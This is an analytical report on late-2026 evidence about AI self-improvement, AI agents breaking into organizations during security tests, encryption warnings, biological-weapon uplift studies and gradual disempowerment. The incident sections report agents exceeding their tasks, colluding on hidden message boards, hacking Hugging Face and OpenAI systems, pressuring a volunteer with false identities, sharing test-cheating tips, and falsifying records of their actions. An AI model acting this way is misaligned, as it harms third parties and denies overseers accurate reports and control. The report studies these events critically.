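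AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The new models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as before. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure. A change in how companies trained and ran their models could account for the acceleration, without AI doing any of the research.

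For a runaway, each round of progress has to raise the pace enough to bring the next round sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, does the arithmetic in a passage that Häggström quotes. It took about a year's worth of progress for AI's contribution to go from modest to a doubling of the pace. If another year's worth doubles the pace again, Anthropic gets there in six months, because it is now moving twice as fast. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks:

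6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

In this calculation, capabilities become infinite within a year. In reality, software efficiency has some limit, though Cotra expects it to be very far from where AI is now. She calls the calculation naive but takes it seriously because she doesn't know which way a more realistic model would move the answer.

Everything here depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of progress as the last. Diminishing returns could easily make it take more. If each doubling needs r times as much progress as the one before, the nth doubling takes

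6 × (r/2)^(n−1) months

When r is 1, this gives Cotra's series. When r is 1.5, the doublings still get shorter, but together they take two years. When r is 2, every doubling takes six months, so progress keeps accelerating without running away. When r is 3, the doublings take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and the acceleration gradually fades. A single measured doubling isn't enough to determine r, so METR's central estimate is compatible with all four cases, which have very different implications for 2027.

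### How forecasters read the result

Cotra draws a second conclusion from METR's estimate, one that doesn't depend on compounding. If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by a factor of much more than two. Better models come partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. METR found that compute was not growing any faster, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If methods and compute used to contribute equally, for instance, methods now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes that discovering methods depends about equally on labour and on chips for experiments. Under that assumption the figure has to be squared, so the researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Adjusting upward for diminishing returns, she arrives at roughly 10 times.

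This is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth more than hiring nine assistants for each of them. Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the match means less than it seems to, because she made several rough assumptions and describes her result as very uncertain. Under the formula Kwa uses, if researchers really were 12 times as fast, research would go almost four times as fast, even without extra chips. Either the staff overestimate how much faster they are, or something else is offsetting much of the gain.

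The assessment caused the AI Futures Project, known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which people lose control of AI in late 2027, to change its forecast sharply. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasters had hardly changed their expectations. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. Like Jurkovic, they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

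They first estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. They use a figure of about 1.7 times, which is AI's effect (2^0.8) if it accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling. By that figure, the real world is about five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. They then projected it forward in several ways.

| What the forecasters extended into the future | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
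|---|---|
| The recent rise in AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

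The first row is the most interesting because it assumes no further acceleration. If the forecasters have measured research taste properly and AI keeps improving at its present rate, it could become a very capable researcher in 2027 without runaway self-improvement. But research taste is among the hardest abilities to measure, and a forecast that extends a straight line from a short stretch of data can easily be off by a year.

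The last row deserves less weight. Even in the most aggressive version of the full model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was under 4 per cent. The forecasters looked at what followed in the rare runs where it did happen, and those runs tend to have fast settings. The model may instead be wrong in some way that none of its runs reflects, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it had failed. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

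Others who accept METR's estimate are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. In a statement that Häggström reproduces, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

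Most of these forecasts are not independent. Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Shlegeris all rely heavily on METR's single assessment of one company, and Shlegeris refers readers to Cotra for the modelling. If METR's number is too high, all three forecasts are probably too early. Mowshowitz relies on it less. The result did not surprise him, and he changed his expectations only slightly because he had made his large changes before it came out. Other people's surprise still matters, however. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even some AI safety specialists underestimated what METR would find.

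### Evidence of a weaker loop

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, reported no comparable acceleration in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name. According to a summary by the news site Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon itself scored above the trend, which the lab put down to more computing power and organizational investment.

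This is direct evidence that a company can automate most of its programming without obviously speeding up its progress. It also fits METR's lower figure for all developers together. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research, or it may have been catching up after slow earlier progress. DeepMind's report doesn't show which is true. DeepMind's index, like Anthropic's, is the company's own.

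In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps to build its successors. Something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, but AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, for instance by offsetting diminishing returns. A measured index is better evidence than an executive's general remark, and it would take a new measurement to overturn October's result.

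In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks that its own employees do, and people graded the results. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff on any task. On a scale where 100 per cent is that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

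These are failures of the judgement an AI would need to improve itself. A system that prefers its own work to better work is a poor choice for deciding which experiments to run next. The test also casts doubt on METR's main measurement. Fable and Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, on which METR's version is based, yet they were 17 points apart on real work. A rise in such an index may therefore be weak evidence that a model does research better.

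The loop could still continue despite these results. A model that reaches 82 per cent of a professional standard can save a professional a lot of time, and people at an AI company can discard its bad ideas. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre. Epoch's work is mostly gathering and explaining evidence about AI, whereas much of AI research involves changing a training method and seeing whether a number improves.

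Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, where a computer or a person can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model very effectively when they can check its answers automatically, because they can reward it for each correct one. No such check exists for whether a research programme is worth three years of work. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they expect the speed of human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

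Some AI research is easy to verify, such as making a program run faster or lowering a model's error on a fixed test, and METR's estimate concerns tasks of that sort. Other parts, such as choosing a new research direction, are open-ended. Self-improvement may well go quickly for a while, as AI exhausts the improvements it can find by trial and measurement, and then slow to the pace of the people who choose what to try. Running many experiments may also make up for poor judgment about which ones to run, since a company that can run a thousand can be less selective than one that can run ten. The published evidence doesn't show which of these is more likely.

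### What this supports about 2027

AI already improves itself in the loose sense that it helps develop new AI. Anthropic, METR and Kavukcuoglu all describe it doing so, and it would be surprising if this contribution shrank in 2027. It is less certain that this speeds up progress everywhere. The public evidence for a doubling comes from one company's scores on tasks with clear answers, and the rest of the evidence isn't public, so readers have to rely on METR's word for it.

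There is a serious possibility that AI will begin to improve itself in 2027 in the strict sense, developing its successors without needing people. The obstacles are real, but nobody has shown that any of them will last another year. It would be likely only if AI's research taste kept improving roughly linearly, or if successive doublings didn't each need much more progress, and there is little evidence for either. Mowshowitz's "under 50 per cent" seems to fit that evidence better than the AI Futures Project's "likely". Jurkovic's date, which the press accounts give only as the earliest one, is reasonable and a weaker claim than some of the forecasts other specialists made that month.

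The evidence will improve fairly soon. If Cotra's simple arithmetic is right, Anthropic's pace should double again by about May 2027, to around four times the old rate. If a new measurement still showed only twice the old rate, that would be strong evidence against a runaway that year, unless the company had deliberately held back. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns, so it may already be holding back. Outsiders will see that measurement only if Anthropic gives METR, or a similar organization, access again.

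## Attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons

Two of the dangers in Jurkovic's letter, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, could kill many people even if AI never learns to improve itself. AI agents broke into several organizations in 2026, and those incidents can be used to judge the danger to infrastructure. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from experiments with volunteers and from the AI companies' own tests.

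### The break-ins the letter probably means

When Jurkovic writes of AI breaking into companies in 2026, he most likely means incidents disclosed that summer. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each announced that AI agents had gone beyond their authorized tasks during security tests. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* warns against grouping the three cases together, because different mistakes caused them, and adds that none happened in ordinary commercial use.

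The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the company Jurkovic mentions in his forum forecasts. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic found several Claude models had hacked three organizations, as early as April, from supposedly sealed test environments. One of the models also planted malicious code in a software repository and tried to obtain money without authorization. In early August, OpenAI disclosed another case of its models hacking companies, which Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes as very similar to Anthropic's.

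Faisal says Jurkovic describes the damage as mostly financial, which is only loosely true. The companies describe copied data, exposed passwords and a great deal of repair work, so the damage was presumably more in staff time than in stolen money.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task requires an agent to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

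OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed.

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed.
- By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. Two days later one of them shared Hugging Face login credentials that it had found exposed on the internet.
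- On 11 and 12 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread to others.
- From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster.
- On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials but had not tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to the police. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600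 actions by the attackers over four and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also broke into four accounts on other public services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI helping to investigate the attack, and published their findings on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when it began, more than 90 per cent joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. Some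 other agents refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

The agents were trying to get a good score on a test. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the answers, but METR's team concluded that they hoped to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and their reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

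About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. The ones the investigators noticed were small tests, meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. This is still one of the more serious findings, because people depend on such records to learn what an agent has done.

OpenAI attributes much of the failure to its own choices. When it later tested a model under the standard ChatGPT setup, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results are good evidence that the safeguards help, although OpenAI tested them knowing what to look for. But OpenAI had such monitoring in July and was not using it on these tests. A company has to apply its safeguards to every internal experiment, and that is usually where the most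 capable models are first used.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. METR's team says that it disclosed in the report anything important to its conclusions that OpenAI removed. It also admits that it had to leave much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents", and that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. The main facts do not depend on METR alone, because the victim reconstructed the attack separately and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it.

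### The British test and the German wiki

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

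In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its alarm and found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. In some runs the agent broke the rules after a faulty instruction led it to treat the exercise as unsolvable within them, but in others it did so despite having everything it needed. AISI cannot yet tell how much the agents' behaviour depended on treating the situation as fictional.

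The German case caused even less damage, but OpenAI handled it worse. For about two months, its agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language site for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in tests. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to carry on. In late August, two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, according to Reuters. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the press had revealed it, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks. In its defence, OpenAI says that the behaviour resembled what it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents.

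The public learned about DseWiki late, and because two outsiders went looking. The known incidents are therefore probably not a complete list, which matters for judging the letter.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Newspapers often describe these agents as having "gone rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides important issues. The headline of *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the question of whether people should stop talking about faulty AI models as if they were human.

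The objection is right about blame. "Rogue" suggests that the agent turned on its master, which draws attention away from the company that ran the test. Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that got out of its author's control and disabled much of the early internet. A court convicted the author. "Rogue" also fits AISI's case badly, because AISI had given its agents internet access and says that they did not escape, although Moody himself counts the case among three of agents "evading containment".

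The objection doesn't make the events less dangerous. A system that attacks a company to raise its test score does the same damage as one that attacks out of hatred, and the score-seeking system may not respond to threats or appeals to its interests. Moody concedes that some of the behaviour is hard to describe without human terms. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who wrote that compared with the cheating she had seen six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorized operation running inside an AI company.

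Cotra's phrase is an impression based on comparing the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness with earlier cases. A takeover would also require keeping control after people had noticed and started switching machines off. In July the agents lost access to Hugging Face as soon as the company cut it off, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening.

### From a company's servers to a power cut

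Attackers who break into a company usually get into its office network, which holds email, customer records and software. A power station or waterworks also has industrial control systems, which open valves, switch circuits and run pumps. To cause a long blackout, an attacker would have to get several things right beyond breaking in.

1. It has to get from the office network to the control systems. Operators often separate the two, though not always well.
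2. It has to understand the equipment at that particular site. Two waterworks may use different machinery, and much of it is old and poorly documented.
3. It has to defeat or avoid the physical protections, such as circuit breakers that trip automatically and valves that staff can turn by hand.
4. It has to do this at many sites at about the same time, because neighbouring regions can otherwise help.
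5. It has to keep the system down for days or weeks while engineers try to restore it.

Past attacks suggest that the last two steps are the hardest. In December 2015, a skilled team of human hackers who had prepared for months cut the power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. People die in large numbers when outages last. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power, many for days, the state counted 246 deaths, mostly from cold. Hackers didn't cause that outage, but it gives some idea of what a long failure in bad weather would do. Mass casualties on a larger scale would probably require a longer or much wider failure that also disrupted water, hospitals and food deliveries.

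An attacker can sometimes stop infrastructure without reaching its control systems. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran dry. Payment systems are more exposed to such attacks than power systems because they consist mostly of software and can't be operated by hand. But banks keep backups and can reverse false transactions, and a payment failure would kill people only if it lasted long enough to stop them getting food or medicine.

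In October, unknown hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to as much as 50°C, spoiling food and starting fires, according to *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026). The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. The attack is closer to Jurkovic's scenario than anything at Hugging Face, because it did physical damage at many sites at once. But nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. Landymore makes a weak argument that they probably did, because so many programmers use it.

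Another lead, from Mexico, appears only in an unvetted online wiki. According to the entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, one person used two AI services to breach nine government targets in about seven weeks, work that would once have taken a team. A water utility was involved, but the entry does not indicate that the water supply failed.

Agents change the odds mainly because a company or criminal can run so many of them. Suppose that a single attempt to get past some barrier succeeds once in a thousand tries. The chance that at least one of 700 independent attempts succeeds is

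1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 0.50

This helps an attacker only if the barrier sometimes fails. If a pump has no network connection, all 700 attempts fail for the same reason. Software barriers are therefore likely to weaken as agents become cheaper and more capable, while physical separation and manual controls should hold up much better. The July agents were already good at the kind of work the first step requires. The later steps require knowledge of machinery and the ability to keep engineers out, and nothing published about those agents shows that they had either.

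### The December warnings about encryption

On 2 December, six days after the letter, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Such discoveries could help an attacker with many targets at once. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

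Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve quickly enough to be useful. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods that should resist it. Governments had expected to have years to switch. The new worry is that AI might find mathematical shortcuts that need no quantum computer.

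Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call to move faster. Paoletto (2026) points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told her that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". The next day NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged cryptographers to re-examine their projections given how quickly AI is improving as an analysis tool. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to switch soon.

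A weakness in encryption could do more harm than most software flaws. A flaw in one company's product endangers that company's customers, but banks, hospitals and power companies often use the same encryption methods. Someone who could break a common method might read payment data or pass off malicious software as a genuine update at many organizations. This would make the fourth step, reaching many sites at once, much easier, but breaking the encryption wouldn't disable a circuit breaker or stop engineers from restoring power.

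The warning supports Jurkovic's general view that AI abilities are reaching essential systems faster than institutions had planned for, but it doesn't prove he was right. Defenders are ahead for now because the companies reported what they had found and replacement methods already exist. The danger depends mostly on how long organizations take to switch, and old equipment in factories and utilities is often the slowest to change.

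### Biological weapons

A biological weapon could kill far more people than a power cut, because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker stops. Since a single successful attack could do this much harm, it would be dangerous for AI to make an attempt feasible for a thousand more people, even if almost none of them wanted to try.

Past cases suggest that wanting to carry out a deadly biological attack is not enough to succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, and its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently harmed nobody. It turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and material that Aum lacked.

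AI could plausibly supply some of the knowledge, and researchers have tried to measure how much. Anthropic ran a small trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested beginners on written and computer-based problems. The research group Active Site tested beginners in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). All three studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

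| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score 63 per cent | Average score 25 per cent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Beginners in biology | Answer difficult biology questions | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |
| Active Site | 153 beginners | Complete a series of laboratory procedures related to making a virus | 5.2 per cent finished | 6.6 per cent finished |

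AI helped a great deal with written tasks but hardly at all with laboratory work. The written results are also consistent with *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), in which Götting and colleagues set 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities.

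The laboratory trial is the best evidence of the three because it measured what people could do, not what they could write down. Its main result is still quite uncertain. The percentages correspond to four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a doubling of a small chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit fits the data best, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a large one.

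The usual explanation for the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working beside someone experienced. A beginner may follow written instructions correctly and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that it has died. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation argued in 2025 that people overrate this obstacle. They wrote that much of what passes for tacit knowledge can be put into words, which an AI system can supply when a beginner gets stuck. Active Site's result is evidence against a strong version of their argument for the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can examine photographs and video of an experiment more reliably.

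Even with better advice, an attacker still needs equipment, a dangerous organism or the means to make one, and a way to spread it. Active Site gave its volunteers a working laboratory. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but no worldwide law requires them all to. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past the screening software. The team worked with suppliers on a fix that catches most but not all of these redesigned proteins.

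Anthropic and OpenAI have treated the risk as serious without claiming to have proved it. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, also as a precaution. Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, use separate programs to check for harmful questions and answers, and ban users who persist.

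Such protections make casual misuse harder, but they have gaps. Almost 90 per cent of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The protections also apply only to models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, run it privately and remove its refusals. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July, safety filters on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face staff when they tried to analyse the attack, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

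The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, so whatever help a commercial model can give today will probably be available without safeguards before the end of 2027. If Active Site's result holds for those models, most beginners will still fail in the laboratory. People who already have some training are a greater concern, because they need less help and none of these trials measured how much AI helps them.

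## Handing decisions and jobs to machines

In Jurkovic's third scenario, as Faisal describes it, political and business leaders hand too much decision-making power to machines. People could lose control this way without any attacker, through a series of choices that each look sensible.

### How advice becomes authority

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an AI system that recommends whether to lend to each small business. At first the officers make the decisions. After a year, the bank finds that officers who overruled the system lost more money than those who followed it. The bank starts asking officers for a written reason whenever they overrule the system, and they overrule it less often.

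A rival bank then lets its own system approve loans without a loan officer, so its customers get an answer in a minute instead of a week. The first bank loses business until it does the same and promises that staff will review the decisions afterwards.

The review soon becomes a formality. If the system decides 2,000 applications a day and a careful check takes 20 minutes, one reviewer can check 24 in an eight-hour day, and three can check fewer than 4 per cent of the total. They may also need another AI system to explain the decisions to them. The experienced loan officers retire, and the bank trains no replacements because it has no work for them. Ten years later the bank still has the legal right to switch the system off, but none of its staff know how to do the lending themselves.

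The pressure in this example comes from the rival, so a regulator could remove it by requiring every bank to keep a person in charge of each loan. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, for example in defence, but no regulator has authority over them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. They think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

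By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national output has gone to labour for over a century. Workers spend their wages on what they want, so companies produce it. If AI did most of the work, households would receive less money in wages, and companies would have less reason to produce for them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would also lose less by ignoring its citizens. The paper compares such a state to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and can afford to be less responsive to their people.

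Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would come to depend on the state for their living just when the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion against such a policy.

The paper describes a milder and a more extreme outcome. In "relative disempowerment" people may live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but no longer decide where society is going. In "absolute disempowerment" they struggle to meet basic needs, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either outcome could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

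In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes this argument for treating technology as the main force in history. In the scenario he criticizes, every feedback loop makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organize against the change and countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so the trend could split, stall or reverse.

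Events in 2026 support him on one point, that people have noticed. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But noticing helps only while people have something to withhold. Strikes and protests put pressure on employers who need the strikers and governments that need their citizens' cooperation. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and resistance is much more likely to succeed early than late. Jedlička doesn't promise a calm outcome either, and thinks the conflict that people start because they expect very powerful AI could be among the most consequential disruptions.

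The comparison with oil states also has a well-known exception in Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example tests only part of the argument.

Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that competition can push organizations to delegate to machines, and that people can keep formal control after losing real control. Their case that the loss would be permanent, and therefore a catastrophe, is less convincing. Their argument is about incentives, so it also doesn't show when the loss would happen, and most institutions change slowly compared with the four years left before Jurkovic's 2030 deadline.

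### Handing over on purpose

In November 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether humanity should deliberately hand control to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a view some call "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) existed. Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, or how most of humanity would give its consent.

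Nobody knows how common support for a handover is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports one. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing her essay, so the number is probably rough. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees agree that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Her article also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI calling this "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and stands to gain from the accusation.

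Supporters of delegation argue that if self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and that refusing to let AI cure diseases or prevent disasters would be wrong for the same reason. The comparison works where everyone agrees on the goal and can measure the result, as with road deaths. It works much less well for setting taxes or sentencing criminals, because people disagree about what a good result would be, and settling that disagreement is a large part of what governments are for.

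Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the day it appeared. In the post that Castro quotes, he argued that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as designing a drug. Williams doesn't believe the denial, and thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

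The distinction holds for a single task but weakens as tasks add up. Approving one loan is a task, but approving all of a country's loans determines which businesses and towns grow. This can happen without anyone choosing to be governed by AI, so an executive can sincerely oppose a handover and still contribute to the one Jurkovic fears.

On 30 November, four days after the letter, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) summarizes two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first is that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human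 abilities grow. The second is that companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

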